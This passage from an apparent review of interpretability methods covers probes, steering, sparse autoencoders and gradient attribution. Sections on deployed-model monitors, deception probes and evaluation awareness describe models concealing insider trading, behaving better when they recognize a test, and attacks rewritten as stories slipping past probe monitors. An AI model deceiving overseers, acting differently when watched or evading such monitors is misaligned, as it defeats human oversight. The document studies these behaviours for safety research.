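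Researchers still use these controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict which activations from a model's reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

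### Contrast-consistent search and representation engineering

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in 2023 the linguist and computer scientist Jacob Andreas joked online that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A few months earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted a probe that could find what a model treats as true without needing statements labeled true or false. This would be useful if AI systems acquire knowledge that people cannot check.

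The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, *p₊* and *p₋*, and training lowers the quantity

*(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²*

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 every time. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 when both are 0.5.

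Casper argued that "contrastive probing" would be a better name and that the paper's related-work discussion ignored the probing literature. He also objected to the word "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of opposing statements. He was right that the classifier is a probe, and the paper calls it one. But it is trained without the correct answers, which an ordinary probe needs. This difference comes from the method, not from the use of a newer language model.

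The new rule also worsens an old problem, which is that a probe may detect a property other than the intended one. A probe trained on labels at least has a known target. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not only truth, can satisfy the new rule. They also added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Probes meant to detect whether a review was positive often detected which word had been added.

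*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, covered more concepts, including honesty and power-seeking. For honesty, they gave a chat model statements along with instructions to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They recorded the activations, took the differences between paired activations, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They used that direction to score new text and added it to the activations to make the model more honest. They also trained models to produce the same shift in activations on their own.

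Belinkov wrote on social media that this kind of work was important but "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. His post tagged Zou and his co-author Dan Hendrycks and described work on reading and controlling language models "at representation level", but it did not give the paper's title. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

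The central steps of representation engineering closely resemble White's. Both compare examples with and without a concept, find a direction, use a dot product to read the concept, and add the direction to change the output. They differ in the models they use and the rule for finding the direction. Representation engineering can get examples by asking a chat model to act out honesty, whereas White needed photographs that people had labeled. Zou and colleagues called representation engineering an "emerging area", but reading and steering with a single direction is partly a repackaging of earlier work. This is less true of training a model to produce the shift.

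### Steering vectors and persona vectors

Alexander Turner and colleagues needed even less data for *activation addition* (2023). To make GPT-2 more affectionate, they subtracted its activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by a chosen strength, and added it to the model's activations on another prompt. This turned a hostile continuation of "I hate you because" into an affectionate one. Later versions averaged over many pairs of prompts, which makes the resulting vector a difference of means. Turner and colleagues credited the smile vectors, and their contribution was to show that the older method also works inside a language model.

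*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, automated the search for directions. A person supplies the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions that might bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under these instructions, and another model judges how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and those for answers that do not.

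The formula was at least ten years old, but the automation was new and required language models that could write and grade the examples. Chen and colleagues also put the vectors to a new use. When training data was likely to make a model more sycophantic, they added the sycophancy vector during training and removed it afterward. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction.

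Steering partly answers the old objection that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. If adding a direction makes a model flatter people, that direction can affect flattery. This does not prove that the model normally uses the direction, because a large enough push in the two-unit example could produce activations that no real sentence produces. White's problem with mixed attributes also remains. If the examples of sycophancy are more cheerful than the others, the vector will contain cheerfulness too.

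### What AxBench found

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested old and new methods on the same models in *AxBench* (2025). They used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. In one test, each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept. Methods were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

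The difference of means and an ordinary linear probe both averaged about 0.94. Asking a language model whether the concept was present did slightly worse, at about 0.93. The rule from *Representation Engineering* averaged about 0.71, so the older ways of finding a direction were clearly better on this test. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached about 0.91. This suggests that most of the task could be done from the words themselves, a warning much like Zhang and Bowman's.

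In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. A zero on any grade made the combined score zero. Simply telling the model to include the concept did best, averaging about 0.9. The difference of means averaged about 0.24 and the linear probe's direction about 0.1, although the two had been equally good at detection. The example with two units shows one way this can happen. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means on both tests.

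Steering could still be useful despite these results, because the models were small and most of the concepts were ordinary topics that are easy to ask for in a prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, narrowed the gap with prompting by training the directions differently. It also found that steering to suppress a concept withstood some attacks that defeated a prompt. But because a well-written prompt is so easy to try, anyone who claims that steering gives better control than earlier tools should compare it with one.

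### Probes that monitor deployed models

Companies began using probes as monitors mainly because probes are cheap to run. A second language model that processes every request can double the cost of running a service. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed, so it adds almost nothing to that cost.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The older method in the paper's comparison scores every token, or word fragment, with a linear probe and averages the scores. This works on short prompts but fails when someone hides a request in a lot of harmless code. If ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, so the probe misses the attack.

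The new design looks for the worst short stretch of text. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

*score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼsⱼ / Σ αⱼ)*

Each sum covers the ten tokens ending at position *t*. The probe learns each token's score *sⱼ* and weight *αⱼ*. With equal weights, the ten suspicious tokens in the example now give a score of 5, however long the prompt is.

The old averaging probe missed 99.1 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the new probe missed 3.0 percent. Both were trained only on shorter prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. The two probes read the same model and learned from the same data, so a better model cannot explain the difference, and the improvement counts as maturation of the method. The new probe's components have precedents, however.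 Text classifiers had taken the maximum over short stretches of text since at least 2011, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, and Anthropic researchers had already proposed taking the maximum of a moving average for probes.

Scoring a prompt by its worst stretch can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt contains many stretches that might look suspicious. One design that used the highest single-token score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore judged the probes by a combined error rate that weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64 percent, compared with 6.18 percent for the old averaging probe.

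The paper claims that one variant of the new probe outperformed all the language models tested, but its results show an error of 2.50 percent for that variant, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes' main advantage is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. The best arrangement used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. When that model was Flash, the error was lower than with Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in these figures was large.

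Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues, describes a system in which probes help screen all conversations and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. They reported that the system needed about 40 times less computation than running their full classifier on everything, and that it refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

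Some of the old objections to probes matter less when the probe is used as a monitor. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's accuracy reveals something about the network or only about the probe. A company that wants to stop cyberattacks doesn't need to settle that question, or know whether the model uses the information the probe detects, as long as the probe catches new attacks.

Memorization is still a problem because a probe that has learned the surface features of its training examples will fail when attackers write differently. In the Gemini tests, the chosen probe missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21 percent of them. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

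### Probes for deception and evaluation awareness

The old objections apply fully when a probe is supposed to reveal a model's intentions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. One of their training sets, adapted from Zou's work, contained simple statements that the model made when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that hides its insider trading from its employer.

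The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, they caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The method was essentially the linear probe of 2016, and Apollo's researchers did not present it as new. The model and the task were new, since the networks of 2016 were not capable of planned deception such as concealing insider trading.

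A probe can score well without detecting an intention to deceive. It might instead detect that the text is about dishonesty, or that the model is playing a dishonest character. Testing on situations unlike the training data makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. The researchers judged the probes too weak to be a robust defense against deception.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's capabilities and safety tests, includes a probe for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. The probe's target is especially hard to label because researchers know which conversations are tests but not which ones the model recognizes as tests. Tests also tend to be tidier and more artificial than real conversations, so a probe could learn to detect artificial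 text, just as White's smile vector picked up the difference between women and men.

Intervening on a model's activations gives stronger evidence. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that the directions affected its behavior, but pushing activations in almost any direction can disturb a model. Such an experiment therefore needs the control that Elazar and colleagues used, which is to make random changes of the same size. If those cause as much misbehavior, the experiment gives no evidence about evaluation awareness.

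## Sparse coding, returned as sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples for. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations without labels. It produces thousands or millions of directions, many of which seem to match something a person can name. Neuroscientists and engineers already had algorithms for finding such directions in the 1990s, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning.

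### One problem and two ways to solve it

Dictionary learning assumes that a list of activations, *h*, is roughly the sum of a few elements from a large set, the dictionary. If *D* is a table with one element in each column, and *z* lists how strongly each element is present, then *h ≈ Dz*, and most of the numbers in *z* are zero. Researchers start with only *h*. Sparse coding looks for the dictionary and the strengths that minimize this sum over all the examples:

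*Σ (‖hᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁)*

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the strengths, multiplied by a constant, *λ*, so an explanation that uses many elements gets a larger penalty. Every element has length 1, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by making the elements longer and the strengths smaller. The usual procedure alternates between searching for the best strengths for each example with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the strengths fixed.

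An SAE minimizes the same sum under one extra condition:

*Σ (‖hᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁), where zᵢ = f(Whᵢ + b)*

A sparse autoencoder computes the strengths in one step with a single network layer, the encoder, instead of running a search for each example. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* together. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few strengths, but some classical algorithms also limit the number of nonzero strengths directly.

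The three directions that illustrated superposition, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), can serve as a dictionary of three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose they stand for dogs, snow and French. A text about dogs in snow, with each concept at strength 1, produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The strengths (1, 1, 0) reconstruct these exactly, but so do (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), because equal amounts of the three elements cancel out. The penalty is lower for the first set, whose strengths add up to 2 rather than 3.5. With *λ* = 0.1, the best strengths are (0.9, 0.9, 0), because lowering the strengths slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Sparse coding finds the right two concepts but underestimates their strengths by a tenth.

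An encoder applies the same weights to every text. Let *w* be its weights for dogs. The output for dogs should be 1 whether a text is about dogs alone, dogs and snow, or dogs and French. Adding snow or French must therefore leave the output unchanged, so the dot product of *w* with each of those directions has to be zero. In two dimensions, only *w* = (0, 0) satisfies both conditions, and those weights give the same output for every text, with or without dogs, so more training can't help. An encoder that uses the concept directions themselves as weights outputs only 0.5 when two concepts occur together, as in the earlier example.

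### What the encoder gives up

O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can occur together, a one-step encoder cannot recover all their strengths, even where a slower algorithm could. They called this shortfall the amortisation gap. In tests with 16 artificial concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, the strengths found by sparse coding matched the true ones over 10 percent better than the SAE's. Sparse coding's dictionary was also about 10 percent closer to the true one.

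O'Neill and Klindt also tried an encoder with an extra hidden layer on the activations of GPT-2. Its reconstruction error was 0.051, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary SAE, and both used about 40 elements at a time. GPT-4 could describe the two sets of features about equally well. This is relevant to a concern Anthropic's researchers raised in 2023, that a stronger method might find information in the activations that the model cannot use. But a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation, so the result doesn't settle the question. They also used a basic SAE, and the gap in reconstruction error may be smaller for later designs.

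In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) put the search back into the SAE using matching pursuit, a 1993 algorithm that picks the element most similar to the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. With the activations (0.5, 0.87), dogs and snow match equally well. Suppose the algorithm picks dogs and gives it a strength of 0.5, which leaves (0, 0.87). Snow now matches best and gets 0.75. After two more steps the strengths are about 0.88 and 0.94, close to the correct values, and French is still zero.

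On a standard set of handwritten digits, the new design reconstructed images more accurately than four common SAEs at every level of sparsity, with half as many parameters. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others leveled off. Costa and colleagues explain that a one-step encoder works well only if the dictionary's elements are nearly perpendicular, whereas related concepts often have similar directions. Digits are a small test, and reconstructing them better does not show that the design would find better features in a language model. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun had already turned a sparse coding algorithm into the layers of a network in 2010.

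### From the visual cortex to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of nature photographs. The elements it learned looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to what certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD in 2006. It became a standard algorithm for dictionary learning, which engineers used to compress images and remove noise. Andrew Ng was teaching the sparse autoencoder under that name at Stanford by 2011, and in 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey described a version that keeps only the *k* largest activations. OpenAI adopted that version in 2024.

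Researchers brought sparse coding to language through word vectors. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse ones, which made the individual dimensions easier to interpret and improved results on a range of tasks. Anant Subramanian and colleagues did much the same with a sparse autoencoder in 2018. Adly Templeton's 2020 undergraduate thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, used existing word vectors as the dictionary, so every element came with a label. In a preliminary experiment, the vector for "swim" became a sum of 0.73 times "swimmers", 0.20 times "dive", 0.19 times "walk" and smaller multiples of three other words. Four years later, Templeton led Anthropic's study of sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the largest of its kind.

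In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues extended sparse coding from word vectors to the activations of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. They found the words that activated each element most strongly and inspected them by hand. Olshausen, who had earlier used sparse coding to model the visual cortex, was a co-author.

Anthropic's 2022 experiments on superposition gave researchers a new reason to look for more features than a network has units. Later that year Conjecture, an AI safety company, made artificial activations from known features and trained a one-layer autoencoder on them. To its researchers' slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the original features, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Conjecture's post on the work described the autoencoder as one of the simplest forms of sparse coding and cited Olshausen and Field.

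In 2023 two groups applied SAEs to language models. Hoagy Cunningham's group published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken's group at Anthropic studied the 512-neuron model with the "God" feature. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million elements on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 2 models.

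"Revival" only partly describes the adoption of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023. Researchers who had applied sparse coding to language before then mostly reported success, so the method had been overlooked there rather than abandoned as a failure. Language models displaced word vectors from their central place after about 2018, and many of the people who took up SAEs came from the AI safety community, which seldom read the word-vector literature. Sparse coding more clearly fell out of favor in image recognition, where networks trained on labeled photographs learned better features after 2012.

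Bricken's group openly acknowledged the connection by putting "dictionary learning" in the title of its paper. Even so, a Stanford AI Lab article on bringing back K-SVD credits the group with first proposing dictionary learning for this purpose, although Yun's paper came out two years earlier. The article also quotes the group's two reasons for choosing an SAE over the established algorithms. An SAE could easily handle very large datasets, and the group worried that the older methods might be "too strong".

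### The classical algorithm at full scale

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removed the first of those reasons by adapting K-SVD to millions of examples. The original algorithm finds the strengths for every example and then updates the elements one at a time. For each element, it takes the examples that use it, works out what the other elements leave unexplained, and replaces the element with the direction that best explains the remainder. Earlier sped-up versions had handled only tens of thousands of examples with hundreds of dimensions.

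The new version updates many elements at once on separate processors, works through the data in batches, and precomputes the products that the search for strengths reuses. With 2.6 million lists of activations and 4,096 elements, it finished in about eight minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the original would have taken over 30 days, but they extrapolated that figure from a smaller problem. They did not compare their version with the faster alternatives, so the speedup of up to 10,000 times is relative to the slowest one.

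They compared the result with SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2, using six measures from SAEBench, a benchmark that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025:

- Loss recovered is how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations.
- Autointerpretability is how well one language model can describe a feature, judged by whether another can use the description to predict where the feature is active.
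- Absorption is whether the dictionary keeps apart concepts that are distinct but usually occur together.
- Sparse probing is whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept.
- Spurious correlation removal is whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue.
- RAVEL is whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language Parisians speak.

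The scaled-up K-SVD beat the basic SAE of 2023 on nearly everything except autointerpretability. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, again except on autointerpretability, so the claim that it is competitive on all six measures is slightly overstated. Valentin and colleagues suspect that K-SVD does worse on autointerpretability because it tends to learn nearly parallel elements. Results on an image model were also mixed. With 32 elements active per image, K-SVD explained more of the variation (82 percent compared with 79) and scored about the same for interpretability, but did worse on sparse probing (0.893 compared with 0.932).

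In 2023, David Klindt and colleagues found that k-means, an even simpler method that assigns each example to a single group, scored higher than SAEs on measures of interpretability for an image network.

If a classical algorithm does about as well as SAEs on the same activations, the quality of the dictionaries comes mostly from the old objective and from modern language models, rather than from the learned encoder. SAEs succeed largely because the activations of these models contain far more to find than the word vectors of the 2010s did. Language models also now write the feature descriptions that Yun and colleagues had to work out by hand.

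SAEs were still useful in 2023, when nobody had a version of K-SVD that could handle the data. Their one-step encoder, though inaccurate, made the work computationally feasible. The largest dictionary in the K-SVD tests had 16,384 elements, about a thousandth as many as OpenAI's largest SAE, so K-SVD has yet to match SAEs at the larger size. The comparison also gives no grounds for calling SAEs repackaged, because Conjecture and Bricken's group both openly named the older method they were using. K-SVD has also improved and can now do in minutes what was impractical before.

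Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms may score alike because both are close to the best possible result. The scores could also be similar because the benchmark doesn't distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-model control on SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of features from each SAE, and they scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they fed in fresh random numbers for every word, so that no word had a consistent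 representation, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

Much of this seems to come from the input words. A random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman found the same problem with probes in 2018.

The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random networks: in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in random networks remained tied to one word or a few. The gap in scores was also larger in smaller models, and Bricken's group had found a clear difference in its one-layer model. Karvonen and colleagues studied networks trained on chess games and found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from them than from random networks.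 So SAEs do find structure learned during training, but a high average interpretability score is not evidence that they have done so.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made part of the SAE random and left the language model intact. They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained 71 percent of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, the 2013 design that keeps the *k* largest strengths, recovered 43 percent.

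Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 while keeping each dictionary element close to a random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for editing facts with RAVEL. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. They used the same layer of the same model as the K-SVD comparison, and two of these tests come from SAEBench. A tie between K-SVD and SAEs on those tests is therefore weak evidence about whether either has found the model's real features.

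The restricted dictionaries were only partly random. Each element could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves room for a learned part three quarters as long as the random part. Completely fixed dictionaries did noticeably worse. They explained 58 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary SAE, and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.73. They did about as well as an ordinary SAE only in sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

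In 2011 Adam Coates and Andrew Ng found that sparse coding worked well for classifying images even with a random dictionary, and that examples drawn at random from the data made a very good dictionary. Templeton described their finding in the 2020 thesis. Researchers who knew it would have had reason to compare SAEs with random dictionaries from the start.

Features also vary from one training run to the next. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 elements, trained on a model with 8 billion weights, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since data rarely determine a single best dictionary, and even when they do, no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Anyone who claims that SAE features are the model's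 own units of thought has to explain why a second run finds mostly different ones.

### Concepts that people already know

If SAEs separate a model's concepts cleanly, their features should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing probes trained on SAE features with probes and other simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. They chose conditions in which they thought SAEs should help: few labeled examples, one answer much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

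SAE probes performed best on some datasets. To test whether this was useful in practice, the researchers compared combinations of methods with and without SAE probes, and found no consistent improvement from including them. SAEs also seemed good at revealing badly labeled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they found a strong baseline and the advantage disappeared.

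In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". Google DeepMind's later monitors for Gemini are probes.

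Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent. But both researchers had helped build Google DeepMind's own SAEs and had little reason to want a negative result. The AxBench results, from a different group, supported the same conclusion.

These results weaken the case for using SAEs as detectors, but they are less informative about the purpose that first made SAEs attractive. In every test, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labeled examples of it. A probe makes full use of the labels, while an SAE learns its dictionary without them, and that dictionary may not contain the concept.

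### Concepts that nobody has thought to look for

Defenders of SAEs argue that the method's real use is discovery. Valentin and colleagues, whose own method competes with SAEs, make the same point about dictionary learning in general. People cannot label misbehavior they have not imagined. Building an attribution graph, which traces how a model's features influence one another, also requires some kind of dictionary.

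A fair way to test discovery is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it, using SAE features, attempts to provoke the model, and searches of its training data. This shows that SAEs can help an investigation, but searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. Outside investigators seldom have the training data, so they would need SAEs more.

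Anthropic still uses SAEs for this kind of work. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, its researchers studied the model using SAE features, probes, and an activation verbalizer. A feature that is active while a model does something odd gives investigators a lead. They can read more examples that activate the feature to check its label, and suppress the feature to see whether the behavior changes.

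A lead of this kind can be valuable even if a second SAE would not have produced it. The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence. An SAE that shows no feature for deception may have missed it, just as most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test missed nearly all the rare features. Someone looking for hidden misbehavior most needs to find rare concepts.

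## Gradient attribution, returned as attribution patching, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

Researchers who find a feature in a language model still have to test whether it affects the model's answers. Switching features off one at a time would show this, but a model can have millions of features, and each needs a separate run. A gradient estimates the effect of every feature in a single backward pass. Researchers had used gradients for years to explain image classifiers before critics showed in 2018 that some of the resulting pictures hardly depended on what the network had learned. Chris Olah had chosen the word "mechanistic" to exclude such methods, but by 2023 researchers in mechanistic interpretability were using gradients again.

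### Saliency maps and flat functions

A saliency map is the gradient of a network's output with respect to each input, drawn as a picture. If *S* is an image classifier's score for "tiger", pixel *i* gets the value *∂S/∂xᵢ*, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. David Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain classifiers in 2010, and Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman did the same for deep image networks in 2013.

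A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the tiger score depends on two inputs, the evidence for stripes, *x₁*, and the evidence for grass, *x₂*:

*S = 10 × min(x₁, 1) + x₂*

With *x₁* = 3 and *x₂* = 1, the score is 11. Increasing the stripes' strength beyond 1 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is (0, 1). A saliency map would highlight the grass and leave the stripes blank. Yet removing the stripes lowers the score from 11 to 1, while removing the grass lowers it only to 10. Multiplying each gradient by its input, another popular method, also gives the stripes zero, because 3 × 0 = 0.

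*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with flatness by averaging. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along a straight line to the actual input:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line)*

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the gradient for stripes is 10 over the first third and 0 after that, so its average is 10/3. Stripes therefore get a share of 3 × 10/3 = 10, and grass gets 1. These shares always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score, which is 11 here.

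### What the 2018 tests found

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early form of the random-model control. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized over 95 percent of them. A map that explains how a network connects images to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

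Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the layers, produced nearly the same maps however many layers had random weights. A method that combined it with GradCAM, which takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, did the same. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training or network.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were given random weights, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape stays visible whatever the gradient is. People looking at the map would have trouble noticing the change.

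Two papers from 2021 narrowed this conclusion further. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every method it tested that left gradients unmodified during the backward pass was sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued that the original results depended partly on the images. In images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights.

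Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim raised a more general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which they first circulated in 2022. They proved that, for reasonably flexible models, a class of methods that includes integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at questions like whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. These are methods whose attributions add up to the output and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions.

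The tiger example shows why. Another network might compute *S = (10/3)x₁ + x₂*. At (3, 1) it also scores 11, and integrated gradients again gives 10 to stripes and 1 to grass. But increasing *x₁* to 4 raises this network's score to 14.3 and leaves the first network's score unchanged. The shares alone therefore can't distinguish the two networks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, testing it by running the model on changed inputs.

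Saliency methods did not disappear after this, and many researchers outside the mechanistic community kept using them. The revival took place inside that community.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, answers a definite question about cause and effect, but needs a separate run for every activation. In 2023 Neel Nanda described a shortcut that he had worked on at Anthropic and called *attribution patching*. Let *a* be an activation in the current run, *a′* its replacement, and *M* some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer. A first-order approximation treats *M* as a straight line near *a*:

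*M(a′) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)*

*M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)*

Activation patching measures the effect on the left side of the second line. The right side estimates that effect, and one run on each prompt plus one backward pass is enough to compute the estimate for every activation in the model.

If *a′* is zero, the estimate is the negative of the gradient times the input. Image researchers had applied the same formula to pixels rather than internal activations. Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues had already used it inside an image network in 2016, to estimate which parts they could prune. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that two other attribution methods, ε-LRP and a form of DeepLift, are equivalent to gradient times input for a common type of network.

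Attribution patching has the same problem with flat functions as gradient attribution. In the tiger example, replacing *x₁* = 3 with 0 changes the output by −10, but the estimate is 0 × (0 − 3) = 0. Language models have many flat regions in their attention heads, which divide a total weight of 1 among earlier words. When a head gives one word nearly all of the weight, small changes to the head's scores have almost no effect, though a large change could shift the weight to another word. Nanda found that the estimates were poor for large activations, such as everything a layer passes on at once, and better for small parts.

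Errors can also come from effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the right answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, and an investigator may overlook the component.

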